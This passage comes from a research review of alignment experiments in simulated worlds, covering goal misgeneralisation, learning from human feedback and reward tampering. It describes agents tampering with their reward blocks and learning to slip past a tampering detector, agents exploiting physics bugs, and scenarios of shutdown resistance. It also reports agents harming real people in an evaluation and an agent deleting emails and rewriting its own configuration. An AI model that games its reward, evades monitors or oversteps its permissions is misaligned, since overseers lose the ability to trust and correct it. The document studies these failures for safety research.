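3. Move the sphere and the player apart, at equal walking distances from the agent's starting point. Swap their positions in half the worlds, in case the agent simply prefers one side.
4. Change one thing at a time. Remove the player, then remove the sphere, then put a black sphere at the player's feet and the purple one elsewhere.

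In step 3, the tester counts the timesteps the agent spends near only the sphere, $T_{\text{s}}$, and near only the player, $T_{\text{p}}$, and calculates

$$\text{preference for the sphere}=\frac{T_{\text{s}}}{T_{\text{s}}+T_{\text{p}}}.$$

An agent that averages 30 timesteps near the sphere and 600 near the player has a preference for the sphere of about 5%, and has clearly learned to go to the player. An agent that averages 10 and 15 has a preference of 40%, but that means very little because it spent almost the whole game near neither. It may be lost, or it may be pursuing something the tester hasn't thought of.

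Judged by their rewards alone, 30 and 10 out of 900, these two agents would look about equally incompetent. This matters more in XLand than in the sphere-visiting world because XLand's reward is never negative, so an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal gets the same zero as one that stands still. The tester should also repeat the training from several random starting points, since chance may decide which goal an agent learns.

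### Whether varied tasks are a remedy

The 2% result makes a good case for variety, because an agent has a reason to learn the difference between the intended goal and the accidental one if even a few training tasks separate them. Shah and colleagues give another example, a grid world where an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games rarely saw the monsters run out, and in longer games they kept collecting shields after the last monster was gone, while agents trained on 100-step games stopped. XLand varies terrain, goals and co-players together, so it should separate goals from the things that accidentally accompany them far more often than any of these small games.

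But variety helps only if it extends to the cues an agent might wrongly follow. The CoinRun agents of Shah and colleagues trained on a set of nearly 100 million generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. The sphere-visiting worlds varied in size, terrain, obstacles and expert speed, but the expert always visited the spheres in the correct order. If a cue holds in every task the generator can produce, more training on those tasks won't teach an agent not to rely on it. Designers can vary a cue only if they think of it, and they have probably already varied the ones they thought of.

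Cues that hold in almost every task are a problem too. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse training in which a share $\alpha$ of levels separates the two goals. If scores range from 0 to 1, an agent that perfectly pursues the accidental goal everywhere falls short of the best possible average by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0+\alpha\times 1=\alpha.$$

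When $\alpha$ is 1%, training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may have produced this agent. The agent could fail on nearly every level in a setting where nearly all levels distinguish between the goals.

Their remedy is to minimize worst-case regret during training, as PAIRED does. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze has high regret on levels where the cheese isn't in its usual corner, so a program looking for high-regret levels will keep choosing them. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ under any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole level. A modified bound covers agents with a partial view, such as XLand's, after allowing for the regret that no such agent can avoid.

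Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one maze and on a dish in another. In the third, the agent needed keys to open chests, and training levels had few keys and many chests, so an agent could learn to hoard keys. They compared random sampling with level replay and with ACCEL, a method that also makes small edits to the levels it has saved.

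With random sampling, the agent needed the goals to be separated in about 10% of levels in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner maze. ACCEL performed well in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, if it could use the exact regret, which a separate program calculated by solving each maze.

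No such program exists for XLand. When regret was estimated from the best score so far, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the key maze. The levels that mattered there had few chests, so the agent seldom got a high score by luck, and the estimate of the achievable score was too low. This fits the doubts Rutherford and colleagues raised about regret estimates in general. When no training level separated the goals, ACCEL worked only if its edits could create such a level. The method also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels, which designers may never have looked at.

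Minimax regret makes good use of rare evidence about the intended goal, but it can't supply evidence that the generator can't produce. AdA trained with level replay, which might have kept it from learning some accidental goals, but its published tests measured skill and adaptation rather than which goal it had learned.

### Asking a language model for feedback

A language model might detect a cue that the designers missed. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this with GPT-4 Turbo and an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and showed the model 300 of the agent's attempts. In 80% of queries, the model's responses stated that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the agent in mazes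 with the cheese anywhere, had the model compare pairs of attempts, and used its preferences to train a new reward for the last third of training.

They repeated the experiment with ten sizes of cheese region. The agent generalised better than one trained on the ordinary reward for seven sizes and equally well for the other three. It did no better when the cheese never moved. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, but it was right 77% of the time when judging whether a path reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing.

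The diagnosis was probably the useful step. The new reward came from mazes where the cheese and the corner were apart, so evidence separating the two goals indirectly entered training. A designer who can build those mazes and compute the reward in them, as in XLand, could train on them directly. The method makes more sense where a designer can show a model new situations but can't score them.

### Giving the agent its goal

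Agents in CoinRun and the sphere-visiting world have to infer from reward what they are supposed to do. XLand gives the agent its goal as an input, which should reduce the ambiguity. A policy that always goes to the other player would do badly on most of XLand's goals, so the agent has to use the input. The 2021 agents evidently used it, since they coped when DeepMind changed the goal halfway through a game.

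The code for "near the purple sphere" means nothing to an untrained network, so including it in the agent's input doesn't remove the ambiguity about which goal the agent has learned. The agent learns what the code means from the games in which the code appears. If another player stands by the sphere in all of those games, the agent could just as well learn that the code means "go to the player".

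The worked test could measure how much the input helps. One agent would train on this goal alone. A second would train on XLand's usual range of goals, with the sphere and the player together only in games that have this goal. In other games, the second agent would meet purple spheres without the player, such as when it has to hold one or put one on an orange floor. It would also learn what "near" means for cubes and pyramids. If it went to the sphere more often than the first agent, the variety of goals would have helped it read the code correctly. That seems likely, but habits can override a goal the agent has been given. For example, AdA was given the goal of getting the yellow cube but kept taking the wrong path.

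Ordinary words have an advantage over XLand's codes because a language model has already learned what "sphere" means from text unrelated to the game. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Starace's 2023 work on describing tasks in natural language. But the model also learns associations that may not fit the game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in grid worlds, with its goal stated in the prompt. The agent succeeded every time it needed a key to get through a door, but it also picked up the key in 17% of runs where the key was useless, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. Some of those pickups may have been accidental, since the agent collects a key just by entering its square.

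### The same failure in language models

Shah and colleagues found an early case in Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They gave it ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x+y-3$. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Given $6+2$, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted the goals "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first" equally well.

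The ambiguity is more serious when the accidental goal involves the people or programs that check the work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if training situations don't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal elsewhere. For example, a model rewarded for answers that a judge marks as correct could learn to give true answers or to give answers the judge will accept. Even if the judge never makes a mistake in training, the rewards don't distinguish these two goals, which lead to different answers once a question is too hard for the judge.

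Judges sometimes make mistakes, and then the reward itself is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this problem from goal misgeneralisation. It uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation and, for a badly specified goal, describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being right. The two problems are hard to distinguish in a deployed model because nobody has a complete record of which training rewards were correct. Shah and colleagues couldn't determine whether InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, gave advice on shoplifting because it had misgeneralised from harmless questions or because its human raters had preferred such answers.

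*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that in a long task, a small difference between the intended and learned goals can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. One proposed safeguard is to have a second model score each step. The evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step separately. Scoring steps would be much less useful against an agent like the one that followed the anti-expert, because that agent walked competently at every step.

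## What these worlds can and cannot test about alignment

XLand suits experiments on goal misgeneralisation because the simulator computes the correct reward and the agent cannot alter it. For the same reasons, researchers can't use XLand to study how an agent learns a goal that people have in mind but no formula defines, or whether an agent would interfere with its reward if it could. Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind researchers used other 3D worlds to study both problems.

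### Human judgement instead of a formula

In XLand, "near" means at most a metre apart. But a person who asks someone to put a cup down nearby has no exact distance in mind, and could have phrased the request in many other ways. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain why they trained agents on people's judgements.

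The agents in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) act in the Playhouse, a simulated house with several rooms. One player gives instructions or asks questions, and the other tries to carry them out or answer. The paper argues that learning this from scratch with live human partners isn't practical, because an agent that starts by acting at random would need far too many interactions, and people are more willing to keep playing with an agent that shows some basic intelligence. The researchers therefore first trained the agent to imitate recordings of people playing together.

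People then watched recorded games and marked the moments when the second player made progress or made a mistake. They made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute games, or 14 per game. Two games are hard to compare when one is about stacking toys and the other about naming colours, so the method compares moments within the same game. A network learns to estimate a utility $U$ from everything that has happened so far. If a rater puts a positive mark between moments $t$ and $t'$, the network should give the later moment a higher utility:

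$$\Pr(t'\text{ better than }t)=\sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'})-U(x_{\le t})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The agent's reward is the change in utility from one timestep to the next,

$$r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t),$$

so its total for the game is the utility at the end minus the utility at the start. This removes one kind of loophole. The XLand agent that kept dropping a sphere in "Stop Rolling" earned points on every drop. Here, an agent that picks up a fruit, drops it and picks it up again gains nothing from the repetition, provided the utility returns to its old level.

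The trained agent succeeded in 89% of interactions when people gave it instructions live, which the paper reports as 92% of the human rate in one place and 93% in another. The comparison with coded rewards is more relevant to XLand. The team also trained agents on six scripted tasks, such as counting objects and putting one next to another, with a program checking for success. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but poorly when people judged them on 162 situations taken from real interactions in the same house.

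For one task, building a tower, the team repeated the cycle of collecting feedback and retraining. After two rounds, with 55,000 and then 66,000 recorded games, human raters scored the agent above human players.

Human raters tend to mark what looks good or bad at the moment, so a necessary step that looks like a mistake counts against the agent. The reward learned from their feedback also penalised plausible wrong answers less than incoherent ones. That ordering is sensible, but it means an agent that doesn't know the answer scores better by making up a convincing one.

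### Learning about danger from imagined accidents

An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to fall off a cliff in order to learn not to. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested a method called ReQueST that moves the falls into a learned simulation. Their arena has two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge ends the game. The method works like this:

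1. People explore the arena while trying to stay away from the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours on this and recorded about 10 million frames.
2. A network learns from the recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions.
3. The program uses this network to generate short video clips. A person draws a curve for each clip, high when the agent is close to an apple and negative when it is close to the edge. The first 500 sketches took eight hours.
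4. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the curves. The program searches for clips that this model scores very high or very low, and a person sketches 200 of those, which took two more hours. This exposes errors in the reward model that an agent could exploit.
5. In the actual arena, the agent simulates 128 random courses of action, each 100 timesteps long. It takes the first 50 actions of the one with the highest predicted reward, then simulates again.

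The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times during training. ReQueST reduced falls by a factor of 3 to 20, and contractors' mistakes caused all the falls that remained in training. Removing every recording of a fall from the training data did not significantly change how safely the agent behaved afterwards.

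Human judgement still had to be supplemented with a coded reward. The sketches rewarded being close to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there. The researchers therefore coded a bonus of 100 points for any moment when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats the apple. With simpler feedback, using only the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the agent ate barely one apple, because only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple disappearing.

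The method also needs people to recognise danger, preferably while it can still be avoided. When an agent approaches an edge, they have some warning. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states between safe and unsafe.

### A reward made of blocks

An agent that learns from people's ratings may be able to raise them more easily by tampering than by doing its task well. Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction. The assistant might get higher ratings by making the user dependent on addictive games, because such a user is easier to please.

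REALab is a 3D apple-collecting world in which an agent can physically tamper with its reward. The learning algorithm gets the reward only from the distance between two loose blocks on the floor. At each timestep, a program places one of them, the offset block, at the correct distance from the starting position of the other, the base block. The algorithm then reads the actual distance between the blocks. If the agent knocks the offset block, one reading is wrong, but if it drags the base block 20 units away, every later reading can be wrong by 20.

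A separate calculation tracks the true reward for evaluation, so the researchers always know it and can measure tampering as the difference between the value the program wrote and the value the algorithm read. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) counted a game as tampered with if this difference ever exceeded 10. In its main task, small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 but ended the game, so the best plan was to eat the small ones first.

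A standard agent tampered in 78% of games. It went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. The agent was doing what its training rewarded, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation.

The researchers then trained a network to detect tampering, penalised the agent when the network detected any, and ended the game if the estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. The detector caught every game with tampering when tested on an agent that had not trained with it. A new agent that trained with the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of games.

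Decoupled approval removes the incentive for the behaviour instead of trying to catch it. One of its two changes to ordinary training is that a supervisor rates each action for its overall consequences, and the agent chooses the action with the best rating without adding up future ratings. An agent trained this way has no reason to walk across the room to reach a block, but it may still grab one that it happens to pass.

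The second change deals with blocks along the way. At each timestep, the agent independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out one, queries the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

In an invented example, an agent next to a block can take an apple, which deserves a rating of 1, or shove the block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent asks about the action it takes, shoving gets 10 and taking the apple gets 1. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, with both options equally likely each time. It shoves the block half the time, so ratings are 5 too high on average. Taking the apple then averages 6 and shoving averages 5, which preserves the correct difference of 1.

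The general proof has the same structure. Let $a$ be the action taken, $k$ the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the true rating and $c$ the error caused by tampering, which depends on $a$ but not on $k$. The expected update to the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

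The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. The error therefore disappears from the average update.

Uesato and colleagues tested two versions. Policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while Q-learning estimates how good each action is.

| Training method | Games with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
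| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement over standard training came from switching to approval, and decoupling removed most of what was left.

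The ratings behind these results came from a network that had already trained on the true rewards, so it could identify good actions. No real project has such a supervisor. A human supervisor would have to judge an action the agent never took and predict where it would have led. The proof also assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. If an assistant persuades its user that one kind of advice is excellent, only that advice gets a higher rating, and decoupling wouldn't cancel the error. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

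Rahtz and colleagues put the same kind of blocks in a second version of their arena. The standard agent again spent its time pushing them apart, and only ReQueST produced agents that could do the task. But the ReQueST agent's reward came from a model outside the arena, so moving the blocks didn't increase it. The experiment therefore shows that people can teach an agent to keep away from such equipment, but not that the agent would still do so if touching it increased its reward.

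### Riding on a box

An agent can also exploit the simulator itself. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, seekers got over the hiders' walls by standing on a box and riding it. Baker and colleagues explain that an agent's movement action pushes its own body whether or not it is on the ground. An agent that grabs the box it is standing on therefore takes the box with it. The reward was correct, since the seekers did get to see the hiders, but the physics allowed a move that is impossible for a real body, so a robot that learned it in simulation could not use it.

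The seekers learned to ride boxes only after 380 million games, about 270 million after the hiders had begun locking the ramps away. A safety test that stopped at 200 million games would have missed this exploit. The agents also went through fewer stages when the researchers randomised the worlds less. A test that finds no exploit therefore shows only that none appeared in those worlds within that much training.

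### What none of these worlds contains

Several questions about current AI systems depend on things that none of these experiments gave their agents, such as knowledge of training and testing. If a language model suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour is hard to interpret, since it might behave differently if it believed nobody was checking. An XLand agent's behaviour doesn't have this ambiguity, because the agent doesn't know that tests exist.

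A researcher could add a cue, such as an orange sky in every game where the agent loses points for tampering. The agent would probably learn to leave the blocks alone under an orange sky and to push them at other times. But this would show only that reinforcement learning can train an agent to follow a rule when it sees a colour. By contrast, a language model might recognise a test unlike anything in its training, because it has read about how people test AI.

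Language is also mostly missing. Playhouse agents answer short questions, and SIMA 2 writes out its reasoning before it acts, but none of the experiments described here lets an agent argue with its supervisor or explain away a mistake. Another AI model usually supervises a current agent by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. XLand's agents produce no written reasoning, so they can't help researchers find out whether a model's reasoning is honest or complete.

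Actions in these worlds also have no lasting consequences. XLand's games end after two minutes, and the blocks in Rahtz and colleagues' arena return to their places after each game. An agent might keep a useful object away from an opponent for a minute, but it can't build up money, copies of itself or influence over people. Those things help with almost any goal, but these worlds can't test whether an agent would seek them for that reason.

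The agents also have nothing to lose if people correct them or shut them down. Kumar and colleagues count resisting shutdown as tampering. Their most alarming example is an AI that runs a company and gradually takes control of the tools its owners use to understand the business, until it can ignore their orders. In 2020, they described this scenario as very far from the systems of the time.

A crude test of whether an agent resists shutdown could be built in an XLand arena. One player could have a button that ends the game early, and the agent would lose points whenever that player pressed it. The agent would very likely learn to block the way to the button. This would be useful for checking methods of preventing such behaviour, but the reward would have taught the agent to resist. It is harder to test whether a model that had never been rewarded for resisting would do so because it understands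 that retraining would change its behaviour.

### Whether the findings carry over

The best argument for these worlds is that researchers can know what really happened in them. In REALab, they can compare every reading with the value the program wrote. Nobody can compare a user's reported satisfaction with what the user would have felt without the assistant's influence. Researchers can also change one part of an experiment and rerun the whole procedure, as Rahtz and colleagues did after removing the recordings of falls.

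Mistakes in these worlds also do little harm. REALab's agents could throw blocks around for thousands of games without hurting anyone. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation in which researchers gave AI agents internet access to test their hacking skills, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

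Kumar and colleagues call REALab "a valid but incomplete unit test", after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program. A method that passes may still fail in the real world, where there are many more ways to tamper, but people should be extremely wary of using a method that fails. This modest claim fits the evidence for standard reinforcement learning well, because an algorithm that maximises the reward it observes has an incentive to tamper in any environment where tampering raises that reward.

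These worlds are less useful for estimating how often other AI systems would tamper. The 78% rate depends partly on where the researchers put the blocks. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover that moving them increased their reward, so the researchers adjusted the distance. The agents could also complete the tasks without ever noticing the blocks, but tampering is hard to separate from a personal assistant's job. The assistant needs to predict how its user will react in order to help, and it could use the same predictions to manipulate the user.

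REALab's agents are also hard to compare with current models because they started with no knowledge of the world and could discover tampering only by moving a block. A language model might read a file and work out from it how its score is calculated. Unlike a small network, it might also understand that the people who wrote the file don't want it to change the score. Greater knowledge could therefore make tampering more or less common, and experiments with blocks can't show which.

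The goals in these worlds also differ in kind from an assistant's. A program can check whether an agent has moved a block or put a sphere near a pyramid, but it takes judgement to decide whether an assistant has informed its user about politics or pushed the user towards one side. People may disagree even with a complete record of the conversation.

So far, mostly methods and general kinds of failure have carried over. Researchers tested learning from human judgement on simple simulated tasks before others used it to train large language models. ReQueST first worked in simple 2D games and then in Rahtz and colleagues' 3D arena, though it needed a more powerful network to predict the images. Goal misgeneralisation has appeared in both game-playing agents and the language model Gopher.

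Specific measurements have transferred less well, even between similar experiments. The tampering detector was accurate until an agent trained against it. Scripted scores in the Playhouse didn't predict how people would judge an agent. Agents in one maze experiment favoured colour over shape, while agents in another favoured shape. A training method's failure in a 3D world is a reasonable warning about that method, but a 6% tampering rate there isn't a reasonable estimate for any deployed system.

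### Is open-ended training itself a risk?

In XLand, a program chose the training tasks and changed them as the agents improved. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that such training is hard to make safe because creativity and control are in tension. The paper distinguishes between the designers' ideal objective, the explicit incentives the program applies, and the incentives the resulting agents act on. In XLand, the designers wanted generally capable agents, the program rewarded agents for satisfying predicates, and one agent repeatedly dropped a sphere.

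Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution as their main example of agents outgrowing their incentives. Evolution's explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, but it produced people who use birth control and care about art and justice. They suggest that most of what is worthwhile in human life comes from this departure, so designers might sometimes want agents to outgrow their incentives too. Evolution is a poor guide for AI developers, though, because people approve of the departure for having produced their own values. Developers are in the position of setting the incentives, and an agent that departs from them could end up with any values.

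Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether people can steer open-ended systems. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, which suggests that directed selection can reshape what evolution has made. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without affecting the pest.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a stronger case for concern, mainly about agents built on language models. They start from the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, in which a system keeps producing artifacts that are both novel and learnable. Let $h(A)$ be the harm done by artifact $A$, and let $M_t$ be what an observer knows at time $t$. The estimated risk is

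$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t].$$

A safety check at time $t$ fails to protect people if an artifact at a later time $t'$ looks acceptable but a still later one, at $t^*$, does not:

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\varepsilon.$$

An open-ended system by definition keeps producing artifacts that are hard to predict. This is a good reason to keep testing it as it changes, but unpredictability doesn't show that such systems tend to become harmful. An agent that kept inventing new ways to stack cubes would meet the definition without endangering anyone. The danger depends on what the system can affect, and Sheth and colleagues accept that art and games can tolerate more novelty than science or robotics.

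The argument also applies only partly to XLand. Sheth and colleagues describe systems with no fixed objective, whereas XLand always rewards agents for satisfying the stated goal, though that goal varies. Training in XLand also ends, so testers can take their time examining the finished agent, although an agent like AdA still adapts within an episode.

Their recent cases involve OpenClaw, a language-model agent that people run on their own accounts. In one, the agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. This serious failure came from the lost instruction, not from a search for novelty. In a more relevant case, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

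Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. As evidence, they report that OpenClaw's public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. But one project in which security lagged behind growth doesn't show that it always must.

One reply to such concerns is that interacting agents may learn to cooperate on their own. Sheth and colleagues answer that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence of safety elsewhere. XLand's version of Chicken supports their point, since two copies of an agent coordinated there without giving anything up. Another reply is that open-ended methods can make AI safer by generating difficult cases to train on. The maze experiments on goal misgeneralisation give this some support, because seeking out high-regret levels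 helped agents learn the intended goal. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit but say the same methods can produce failures that are harder to foresee.

Hughes and colleagues, who favour open-ended AI, argue that safety work should proceed alongside the development of these systems, because the right solutions may depend on how a system works. They treat safety as a minimum specification and say that nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system without it. Sheth and colleagues first state that people must address the risks before further development, but later say they don't want to constrain development broadly. If the later statement is taken as their position, they largely agree with Hughes and colleagues.

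Ecoffet and colleagues proposed experiments that could replace some of this argument with data, and generated worlds are well suited to running them. In one, researchers would partly train a system, copy it several times, and continue training each copy with different random numbers to see how far the copies diverge. The copies might end up with similar skills but pursue different goals when a test separates the intended goal from an accidental one. If so, researchers could learn little about the other copies by testing one. In another experiment, they would train agents in a simple simulator and test them in a more accurate one that stands in for reality.
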